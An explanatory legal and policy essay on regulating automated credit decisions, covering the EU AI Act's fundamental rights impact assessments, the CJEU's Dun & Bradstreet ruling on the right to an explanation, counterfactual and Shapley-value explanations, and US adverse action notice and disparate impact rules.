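Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for nearly every use on the Annex III list. Any organisation that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, must also carry one out.

| Deployer and use | FRIA required? |
|---|---|
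| Bank scoring people who apply for loans | Yes |
| Insurer pricing life or health cover for individuals | Yes |
| City council deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits | Yes |
| City council sorting job applications | Yes |
| Ordinary private company sorting job applications | No |
| Bank using AI solely to detect financial fraud | No |
| Public water company using AI as a safety component | No |

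A bank would probably have to assess its loan model but not the software that sorts its job applicants, even though the Act classes both as high-risk. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), a critique by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists "limited scope" among the FRIA's weaknesses. The hiring gap supports that complaint, because a job applicant has as much reason to worry about discrimination as a borrower does, and the employer is the one who knows how it uses the ranking.

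Even an organisation within scope may not need a new assessment. The duty applies to the first use of a system, and "in similar cases" the organisation may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the developer. This is reasonable for a bank that introduces the same model at a second branch, but it works poorly if fifty banks with different cutoffs and customers adopt the developer's assessment. Each bank also decides for itself when its answers are out of date and must be updated.

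After completing the assessment, the bank notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and submits the completed template. For lending systems, that authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor. This makes sense because the supervisor already inspects the bank and understands credit risk, although it may know less about discrimination. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documents when their work requires it, and under the amendment they request them from the market surveillance authority.

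The supervisor receives the assessment but does not have to approve it. Article 27 contains no waiting period, so the bank can notify the supervisor and start scoring applicants. Canadian departments also decide for themselves at the lower levels, but they must publish the assessment and, from Level II upwards, get peer review. In the EU, public authorities must put a summary of the FRIA's findings in a database, but private banks do not. A refused applicant will learn that the bank used a high-risk system and has a right under Article 86 to an explanation of its role, but she has no right to read the FRIA.

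Article 99 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for breaching a list of provisions. The list includes the general duties of deployers in Article 26 but omits Article 27, which requires the FRIA. Member states must still set penalties for other infringements, so a bank that skips its FRIA could be fined, but the amount may depend on the country. Sending false or incomplete information to an authority carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover, which gives a bank some reason to be accurate in what it submits.

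The amendment closed this gap in a few cases. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, can now impose the larger fine for breaking any applicable provision, including those missing from the list. It mainly supervises systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and it can act against a deployer only if the deployer belongs to the developer's corporate group. The national supervisor is still responsible for the bank in the example.

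### Data protection and the missing template

Our bank will almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment as well, because it handles sensitive financial information about thousands of people. The two assessments overlap, since both describe the process, the people it affects and the risks to them.

Under the 2024 wording of Article 27(4), the FRIA had to "complement" the data protection assessment when that assessment already met some of the requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that sentence. The bank may now insert cross-references to its data protection assessment, or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA. This avoids writing the same description twice without reducing anyone's protection.

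Relying on the data protection assessment could still weaken the FRIA in practice. A data protection team tends to focus on the people whose data the bank holds and what could go wrong with that data. The 600 wrongly refused borrowers may have accurate and secure files, so a bank that copies most of its answers from the data protection assessment could miss them, along with the partners and children who have no file. If the FRIA refers to section 4 of a document that only the bank has, the supervisor will also have to request that document.

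Much therefore depends on the template. Article 27(5) requires the AI Office to develop a template questionnaire, with an automated tool, that organisations can use to comply "in a simplified manner". The AI Office was still working on it when the EU adopted the amendment in mid-2026, and Article 27 sets no deadline. The amended text adds that the template must accommodate the new cross-references. A good question on element (d) would ask for error rates by group and the number of people each rate is based on, but the law also permits a bad one, such as a box for "risks identified" that the bank could fill with a sentence about staff training.

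### A fuller method, and the case against self-assessment

Several European institutions and scholars have proposed their own methods, and the Netherlands already had a rights assessment for public algorithms. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, set out an influential model in a 2024 article on the FRIA. The assessor rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with the number of people exposed, and severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. The assessor then chooses safeguards and rates the remaining risk.

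For the credit model, the non-discrimination rating would start from the 15 percent error rate and the 4,000 people exposed to it. Gravity would vary between applicants, since someone who can borrow the same amount from another lender next week suffers less than someone who needed the money to keep a home. If sending everyone with a short credit history to an officer cut wrong refusals from 600 to 200, the likelihood of harm would fall, but the severity of each remaining refusal would stay the same.

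Mantelero keeps the ratings for different rights separate, so excellent data security can't compensate for discrimination, whereas in Canada's single score it could. It seems right for any template to keep this separation. The ratings are still matters of judgement, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether a refused loan is a moderate or a grave harm. But their disagreement would be about a specific rating, which gives a supervisor more to examine than a general paragraph about fairness.

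The other main objection, which no method fixes, is that the bank judges its own work. CECU describes the procedural safeguards as "minimal" and calls for affected people to participate in FRIAs and for better transparency and enforcement. Article 27 does not mention participation, but a non-binding recital in the 2024 Act suggests that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A bank can therefore consult nobody and, unlike a Canadian department, does not have to give a reason.

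Consultation would probably have improved the example. Recent immigrants could have told the bank that the model ignores their years of good payment records abroad. An assessor looking only at error rates would see that the model does badly on short histories, but would not learn that better information exists. But consultation costs money, and a small lender that buys a standard product cannot reasonably hold public hearings on it. One compromise would be to require public authorities and large banks to consult the people affected, and to let smaller lenders rely on studies by consumer groups.

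There is little evidence on how organisations will handle the task. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) summarises the scope of a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, which interviewed AI developers, vendors and users about education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits, but not lending. The interviews took place before anyone had to complete a FRIA, so they can identify difficulties but can't show whether the assessment changes what organisations do.

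### The postponement

The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for systems on the Annex III list, including the FRIA, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. This later date affects the developer's documents but not the FRIA, because Article 27 covers only systems on the Annex III list. A hospital that uses AI built into a scanner will receive the developer's instructions, but using the scanner will not by itself oblige the hospital to assess the effects on patients' rights.

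The European Union says the delay was needed mainly because technical standards for developers and other guidance were late, and because member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. In its view, starting on time would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

These reasons are stronger for developers than for the bank. A developer that has to demonstrate "an appropriate level of accuracy" may well need a technical standard to define that, but the bank can write down its cutoffs, name the people it may harm and set up a complaints procedure without one. It does need the developer's instructions in order to estimate error rates, and a supervisor to send the result to. A shorter delay for the FRIA alone would have produced assessments with a weak element (d), though these might still have been useful practice.

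The amendment also clarified which older systems are exempt. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk requirements apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital, the date of the first sale applies to the whole product line. If the software company sells its scoring model to one bank in November 2027, it can sell the same model to others in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. The article's wording covers users as well as developers, so a bank that first buys the model in 2029 would apparently not need a FRIA either.

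Lenders regularly retrain credit models on recent data, which can alter who gets a loan without changing the software. Neither the article nor the recital settles whether this counts as a significant change in design. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private bank has no deadline if its model is unchanged.

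## A refused phone contract in Vienna and the right to an explanation

A refused borrower can't read her bank's FRIA, but EU data protection law may already entitle her to an explanation of why she was refused. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, confirmed this in February 2025 in a dispute over a refused €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

An Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which sells credit assessments. The CJEU's judgment in the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), identifies her only as CK. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the check. D&B went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her any more. The Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company in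 October 2019. D&B had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the judges found that nobody could understand from this how it had arrived at her score.

That ruling became final, but CK still learned nothing. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had given her no further information. She then sued the city. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what D&B should hand over, and the expert produced a demanding list:

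- the personal data D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value D&B gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

To let her check all this, D&B would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The information D&B gave CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the actual profile had marked her as unable to pay €10 a month. This discrepancy gave the Vienna court good reason to want a check. In 2022 it asked the CJEU how much CK could demand to know, and whether she must be able to verify it.

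### Whose decision it was

CK's claim rested on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

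A credit agency can try to avoid both articles by arguing that it only calculates a number and that the phone operator makes the decision. The operator can truthfully say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the number, so the customer gets no explanation from either company.

The CJEU had already dealt with this problem in its 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract, according to *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note on the two cases by the law firm Arthur Cox. CK could therefore demand an explanation from D&B, the company that knew how the score was calculated. The judgment did not settle how much D&B had to tell her.

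The phrase "draws strongly" leaves some room for argument, since an operator might weigh the score against a customer's payment record. But an operator can't escape Article 22 just by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance et al., 2025), an article on the legal requirements, notes that regulators expect the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

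### What the company has to explain

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the regulation mentions one explicitly only in a recital, part of the non-binding introduction. The CJEU nevertheless held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The court reasoned that Article 22 lets a person contest a decision, and that she can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

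The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how it used them.

The company can't just send her a complex formula, an algorithm or a detailed description of every step, because a layperson could not follow them. The system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining the decision. A lender that uses a neural network therefore can't just print its millions of weights, or refuse to explain a decision because nobody understands them.

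This makes part of the expert's list unnecessary. The Court cited official guidelines that do not require a company to disclose its full algorithm. It objected to sending a complex formula on its own, but the three-part sum on the loan scorecard described earlier is probably simple enough to give to an applicant. The law requires an explanation of the decision, and for a simple model the calculation can provide one.

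The words "actually applied" could matter a great deal for opaque models, because a neat but wrong post-hoc explanation would not describe the procedure the lender used. The Court set no test for whether an explanation matches that procedure. It did address the contradiction in CK's case, saying that D&B had to explain any difference between its real profile of her and the result it had reported.

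The judgment lets CK verify less than the expert would have. She can check that her personal data are correct, because Article 15 separately entitles her to see them, but the Court did not give her a direct way to check that D&B's account of its own method is true. It also did not decide what D&B must hand over, because it rules on the law and leaves the dispute to the national court.

### Trade secrets

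EU law protects business information as a trade secret if it is secret, if its secrecy gives it commercial value, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

The CJEU rejected that rule, holding that member states cannot fix the result in advance for every case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Under the GDPR's recitals, trade secrets should not lead to a refusal of all information.

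This is a sensible compromise, because the company no longer judges its own claim to secrecy. It also lets officials examine the other customers' scores on the expert's list without showing them to CK. But it depends on those officials being able to read a scoring model, and CK may have to argue for disclosing something she has never seen. Six months after the judgment, Evans and colleagues wrote that many questions remained about how the process would work.

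Most disputes may never get that far, because a company can often explain a refusal without revealing much about its formula, by telling the customer what would have changed the result.

### Many true answers to one question

The CJEU suggested this approach itself, saying the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one about the loan applicant's card balance. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these as a way to explain automated decisions without describing how the model works internally. Their example is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who would have got it on £45,000. In their definition, everything else stays the same and the change is ideally as small as possible.

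Suppose a credit agency scores phone customers by adding their age, 3 points for each year at their current address, and 12 points if they live in a district with few unpaid bills. The operator accepts anyone with 60 points. A customer aged 30 has spent 6 years at an address in a poorer district:

30 + 3 × 6 + 0 = 48

She needs 12 more points, and a change to any one of the three inputs could supply them:

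| Change | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years at her address instead of 6 | 30 + 30 + 0 | 60 |
| Aged 42 instead of 30 | 42 + 18 + 0 | 60 |
| A district with few unpaid bills | 30 + 18 + 12 | 60 |

All three statements are true. The agency would probably prefer to tell her about the years at her address, because that sounds like a reasonable test of stability. The third statement would show that the agency lowers people's scores because of where they live, and a district can be a proxy for ethnicity.

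The first statement is also poor advice because it suggests that she has to wait four years, when three would be enough. In three years she will be 33 and will have spent 9 years at the address, which makes 33 + 27 = 60. The error arises because the counterfactual holds everything else constant, including her age. Wachter and colleagues knew that the smallest change is not always the most useful one to report, and they recommended giving people several different counterfactuals, including combined changes that could realistically happen. The CJEU did not require more than one counterfactual.

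One remedy is to make the company report the smallest change that would have reversed its decision, but the rule would have to define "smallest". Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* how much freedom the company has without a definition. In one example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model would have accepted a man of the same age in a temporary job on €28,000, or a woman of 31 in a permanent job on €26,000. If the smallest change is the one that alters the fewest facts, the lender must report the first, which changes only gender and income and so exposes the role of gender.

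The lender can instead measure distance. It divides each difference in income or age by the range among the candidate explanations, and counts a change of gender or job type as 1. The distances are then:

√(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for the man on €28,000

√(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for the woman with the permanent job

By this measure, which is equally reasonable, the second explanation is closer, so the letter no longer mentions gender. The lender can look at all the candidate explanations before it announces which measure it uses.

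Hinns and colleagues also tested whether an outside auditor could detect such selection. Even an auditor with full access to the procedure often could not detect it, because honest explanations vary widely in distance, plausibility and number of changes. The researchers recommend fixing and standardising the procedure in advance, which seems right.

But a regulator with access to the model has the simpler option of changing the applicant's gender, leaving everything else the same and comparing the two scores, without relying on the lender's explanation. This test would detect a model that uses gender directly, but not the phone agency's use of districts. To detect that, the regulator would have to compare results across ethnic groups.

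### Advice for next time, or grounds for complaint

A counterfactual may be more useful for getting a contract in the future than for challenging a refusal. Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish these two purposes in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. To contest a decision, a person needs information that gives her grounds to demand its withdrawal, and they argue that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation.

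The phone example only partly supports them. If the customer has lived at her address for 10 years and the agency recorded 6, she can spot the mistake in the letter, because it states the value the agency used. If the agency put her in the wrong district but wrote to her about her years at the address, she would have to ask for a copy of her data to find the mistake. In CK's case, the reported result contradicted the real one, and no list of changes that would have improved her score could have explained that.

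The Court based the right to an explanation mainly on the need to contest decisions, but the form of explanation it gave as an example is often poor for that purpose. A national court doesn't have to accept such an explanation as sufficient in every case, and probably shouldn't when the person suspects an error.

Huang and Grote suggest letting people test changes of their own on the model a limited number of times. The phone customer could then ask about the district herself. The limit would matter to the agency because, if each answer included the new score, she could use three well-chosen questions to work out how many points each of the three inputs was worth. An answer of only "accepted" or "refused" would reveal less, and a more complicated model would be harder to reconstruct.

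### The AI Act's narrower gap

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, but not to critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly serious effect on the person, and she must consider that effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
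|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | The person whose data the company used | Any affected person, which may include an organisation |
| Which decisions | Those that software makes alone | Those based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human decides |
| Who must answer | The organisation that controls the use of the data | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

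Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly extends the right to decisions in which a human takes a real part. The bank in the previous section automatically refused everyone whose estimated risk was above 10 percent, and those applicants could seek an explanation under the GDPR. An applicant in the middle band whom a loan officer refused after considering the score would need Article 86. Even for these applicants, Article 86 may add little, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a similar right.

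The deployer has to provide the explanation because it knows what part the score played in the decision, but it may need the developer's help to explain the score itself. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that developers include "explanation cards" with their instructions, which deployers could use to write their own explanations. Without something like these cards, a bank may be able to explain its cutoff and its officer's reasons but not the score.

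CK's case would fit Article 86 awkwardly. The article covers decisions "taken by the deployer", but D&B ran the check and the phone operator refused the contract. If the operator only received a score, it may not have been using the system in the sense the Act requires. The SCHUFA judgment solved this problem for the GDPR by treating the score as a decision, but a court would have to extend that reasoning to the AI Act. Article 86 would probably not cover a formula that somebody wrote by hand, because the Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, a condition the GDPR does not have.

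### An uncertain starting date

It is unsettled whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendment postponed three sections of Chapter III to December 2027 for Annex III systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and makes no exception for Article 86, so on a literal reading the right already applies.

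The AI Act's right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A refused borrower could argue that credit scoring is on the published Annex III list of high-risk systems. She could add that the European Union justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and a bank needs neither to explain why it refused her.

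Article 111's exemption for older systems is a bigger obstacle for her. It exempts them from the whole Act except its prohibitions, and every system in use today predates December 2027. The later date therefore seems the better reading for private companies, and a bank that never significantly changes its model might not have to give an Article 86 explanation even then.

For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request, although its text may change too. The EU is still negotiating amendments to it as part of the wider package that produced the AI Act delay. The amendments were not yet law when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* described the package in summer 2026. The consultancy usd expects agreement in the first half of 2027, according to its guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

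The United Kingdom has already loosened its version of the regulation. Evans and colleagues explain that a new act lifts the general ban on fully automated decisions, except for those that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. People keep the rights to be informed, to have a human intervene and to contest the result. A British phone company would have more freedom to let software refuse a customer, but would still have to explain the refusal.

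## Reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders must give refused applicants reasons, whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision. The requirement comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in the 1970s to stop lenders from discriminating against women and later extended to race, age and other characteristics. Congress added this duty in 1976. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes, sets out the details.

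A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses a loan, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. Under the CFPB's rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, most lenders have 30 days from receiving a complete application to send the notice in writing. The notice can include the reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. An American applicant therefore automatically gets at least the offer of an explanation, whereas CK, the customer in the Vienna case, had to request one and then go to court over it.

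### What the notice must contain

The reasons a lender gives must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the passing score. Under the official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender has to list a principal factor, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

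She may still learn very little, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender can write "length of residence", even though "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. The loan applicant who was 30 points short because of her card balance could receive a notice that says only "proportion of credit limit in use". That would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell her that the scorecard penalises anything above 30 percent, or how close she came to approval.

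When software and people share a credit decision, the lender must draw its reasons for refusal from the part of the process that the applicant failed. The European bank described earlier refused some applicants automatically and sent a middle band to loan officers. In the United States, it would have to give those refused automatically reasons based on the model. If an officer refused someone in the middle band, the reasons would have to come from both the model and the officer's review.

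Many lenders also buy a credit score from another company. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose that score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. Lenders must still give the reasons ECOA requires, because the factors that lowered the score may not be why they refused the loan.

### Two withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) concluded that ECOA doesn't permit lenders to use a model so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations, because these only approximate the model, and warned that validation might be impossible for some models.

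A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), concerned the agency's sample notice, which has a checklist of common reasons. Lenders must not tick the nearest reason on the list if it isn't the real one. If a lender uses a model and refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes that profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a cardholder's limit because of where she shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods instead of writing "purchasing history".

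The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), explained that the agency now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The agency was also cutting back enforcement and saw no reason to protect anyone who had relied on non-binding documents. It didn't criticise the content of either circular and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

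Lenders' legal duties stayed the same. Soon afterwards, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that publishes guides for borrowers' lawyers, wrote that the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation all remain in force. It added that the CFPB can't easily withdraw the last two because they went through public notice and comment (NCLC, 2025). The 2023 circular had stated that it had no power to impose legal requirements, and much of it restated Regulation B. For example, a comment in the regulation's appendix already warns lenders that ticking the closest factor on the form isn't enough. The CFPB's 2026 changes to Regulation B, discussed below, also did not change the notice requirements.

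The footnote on post-hoc explanations is a greater loss, because neither the rule nor its official interpretation mentions them. A duty to check these approximations arguably still follows from the word "accurately", since a lender that has never checked them can't know whether its reasons are accurate. But a lender can now dispute this without contradicting its regulator, and the CFPB has said that it won't prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance. An applicant who suspects that the reasons she was given are wrong may have to sue, or turn to a state attorney general or another federal agency.

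### Dividing a score among its inputs

A lender with an opaque model often uses Shapley values to identify its reasons for refusing credit. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game fairly among its players. In lending, the method treats the model's inputs as the players and divides the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline score among them.

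Suppose a lender scores people with this formula, where utilisation is the percentage of their card limit in use:

score = 700 − 2 × utilisation + 5 × years of credit history

The applicant uses 60 percent of her limit and has 4 years of history:

700 − 120 + 20 = 600

The lender approves applicants who score at least 650. It first compares the refused applicant with a baseline of 50 percent utilisation and 10 years of credit history, which scores 650. She scores 50 points lower. Her history is 6 years shorter, which accounts for 30 of those points, and her higher utilisation accounts for the other 20, so the main reason for the refusal is her short history. The lender then compares her with a baseline of 20 percent utilisation and 6 years of history, which scores 690. She scores 90 points below this baseline, and her utilisation accounts for nearly all of the difference.

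| Baseline | Baseline score | Points lost to utilisation | Points lost to history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, 10 years | 650 | 20 | 30 | Short history |
| 20 percent, 6 years | 690 | 80 | 10 | High utilisation |

The applicant, the model and the refusal are the same in both rows, and the arithmetic is correct in both.

Simple subtraction works here because each input affects the score separately. In most machine learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose the formula also deducts 30 points from anyone who uses more than 55 percent of their limit and has less than 5 years of history. The applicant now scores 570, which is 80 points below the first baseline, and it isn't obvious which input the extra 30 points should be attributed to.

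To calculate the Shapley values, the lender starts from the baseline and changes one input at a time to the applicant's value. It does this in every possible order and averages the results:

| Order of changes | Points lost to utilisation | Points lost to history |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation, then history | 20 | 60 |
| History, then utilisation | 50 | 30 |
| **Average** | **35** | **45** |

Whichever input changes second triggers the penalty, so the average splits it equally between the two. Shapley values always add up to the whole gap, which here is 80 points. Much of their appeal is that the lender can account for the whole gap without having to decide how to divide a joint effect between the inputs.

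The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion possible combinations of baseline and applicant values, so software usually samples them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. Some combinations also describe people who can't exist, such as a 22-year-old with 25 years of credit history. The model still scores these combinations, and the scores can affect the reasons given to a real applicant.

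### Choosing the baseline

The official interpretation allows two baselines for scoring systems. A lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. These match the two baselines in the example if people near the 650 mark average 50 percent utilisation and 10 years of history, and all applicants average 20 percent and 6 years. The lender could then give either short history or high utilisation as the main reason and still follow an approved method. The interpretation doesn't require the lender to choose a method before seeing the results.

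The choice of baseline hardly matters when a model has two inputs, because the notice would probably list both. But if the model has 30 inputs and the lender gives four reasons, the baseline can determine whether the applicant learns about a factor at all. As with counterfactual explanations, a lender that doesn't want to mention the applicant's postcode has some room to leave it out, unless regulators require it to fix one baseline in advance.

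The pass-mark baseline seems the better choice for a refusal, because it compares the applicant with people who only just succeeded. But it ranks length of history as the biggest reason, though that may not be the most useful reason for her to know. Under the original formula, she needs 50 more points, which she could get by waiting ten years for a longer history or by reducing her utilisation from 60 to 35 percent, perhaps within a few months. A counterfactual explanation could have shown her how far to reduce her card balance, but Regulation B doesn't require one.

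Both approved methods were designed for scorecards, in which every factor has its own points. For a scorecard that only adds up those points, Shapley values are identical to the approved methods' results. The interpretation also allows any method that produces "substantially similar" results, but a neural network has no separate points for each factor, so the approved methods give no results for comparison. Shapley values are probably a reasonable extension of those methods, though the text is inconclusive.

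A lender can test the reasons it gives. It can change the factors listed in the notice to their baseline values, run the model again and see whether the score improves more than it does when other factors are changed. It can also repeat the calculation with a different sample of baseline applicants. If the fourth reason is different every time, it's hard to defend as a principal reason. The lender can also run the software on a scorecard, for which it already knows the correct reasons.

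These tests also show how easily people can misread Shapley values. In the example with the penalty, history had a value of 45 points, but giving the applicant 10 years of history would raise her score by 60, because it would also remove the penalty. If a lender told her this would add 45 points, it would be wrong, even though it had calculated the Shapley value correctly.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

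Even accurate notices can't show whether a model refuses one ethnic group far more often than another. A lender has to compare outcomes across groups to find out, for instance with the adverse impact ratio.

Until July 2026, Regulation B gave lenders a strong reason to do this. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* reproduces the old official interpretation, under which a neutral practice with a disparate impact could be unlawful. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need, but only if less disparate means could not reasonably meet that need "as well". A model that meets the need as well with less disparate impact is called a less discriminatory alternative.

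Machine learning makes such alternatives easier to look for. Developers can often train many models on the same data that are about equally accurate overall but refuse different people. They can remove variables, combine them differently or make the training process penalise gaps between groups, and then compare the results. Suppose a lender has 8,000 applicants from group A and 2,000 from group B:

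| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | Adverse impact ratio | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 4,800 (60 percent) | 840 (42 percent) | 0.70 | 226 |
| Alternative | 4,720 (59 percent) | 980 (49 percent) | 0.83 | 234 |

The alternative approves 140 more people from group B and 80 fewer from group A, which leads to 8 more defaults and 52 more repaid loans. If each default costs the lender $5,000 and each repaid loan earns it $300, the lender loses $40,000 and gains $15,600. It is $24,400 worse off, which is about 5 percent of its profit on these loans.

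It's debatable whether the alternative serves the lender's business need "as well". A strict reading would let the lender keep its current model because the alternative earns less. But the interpretation also contained the word "reasonably", and a borrower's lawyer could argue that it is reasonable to earn 5 percent less in order to make 140 loans. The old text gave no figure, so lenders had to guess how much profit a court would expect them to give up.

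The method that produces reasons for individuals can also guide this search. With the two-input formula, suppose group A averages 40 percent utilisation and 9 years of history, and group B averages 45 percent and 5 years. Group B's average score is 30 points lower, and history accounts for 20 of those points. The lender might then test whether records of rent payments could partly substitute for a long credit history. Deleting history could widen the gap if the retrained model relies more on another variable that is more closely tied to group membership.

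Regulation B restricts the collection of information such as race, so lenders outside the mortgage market often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Mistakes in those estimates can hide part of a gap between groups. If a lender tries 500 models and picks the fairest, that model's result will be partly due to luck, so the lender should measure the gap again on applicants it didn't use in the search.

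### The rule of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed disparate impact, known as the "effects test", from Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July. Under the new text, ECOA doesn't prohibit neutral practices because of their effects alone. A borrower must show that the lender meant to treat people differently, for example by deliberately using postcodes as a proxy for race.

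Enforcement had changed earlier. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. According to *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B*, a note by the law firm Hinshaw, the CFPB had already closed the parts of its examinations and investigations that depended on disparate impact and ended orders based on it.

The agency bases its main argument on the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids discrimination against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed characteristics, which the CFPB reads as referring to the lender's reasons for acting. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, partly because its text refers to the consequences of an action. ECOA has no equivalent phrase. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation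 B* reports that the CFPB also noted that the Court has not recognised disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. The agency decided that aligning the regulation with the statute mattered more than the interests of people who had relied on the old reading.

NCLC disagrees with this reading. It points out that Congress modelled ECOA on employment law after the Supreme Court had recognised disparate impact there in 1971, and that a Senate report from the time shows Congress intended to apply the same approach to credit. Regulators of both parties kept the effects test for almost 50 years, and Congress amended ECOA several times without rejecting it. This is good evidence of what Congress meant in 1976. But the CFPB has the stronger argument if a court looks mainly at the text, as federal courts now tend to do.

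The rule may also discourage lenders from voluntarily searching for fairer models. It still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if the lender designed them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by race or another protected characteristic. If the alternative model refused an applicant from group A, the applicant could argue that the lender chose it to advantage group B. The lender could reply that it had only dropped a variable it didn't need, and that none of the remaining criteria was a proxy for race. That defence seems good, but a cautious lender might prefer not to run the search.

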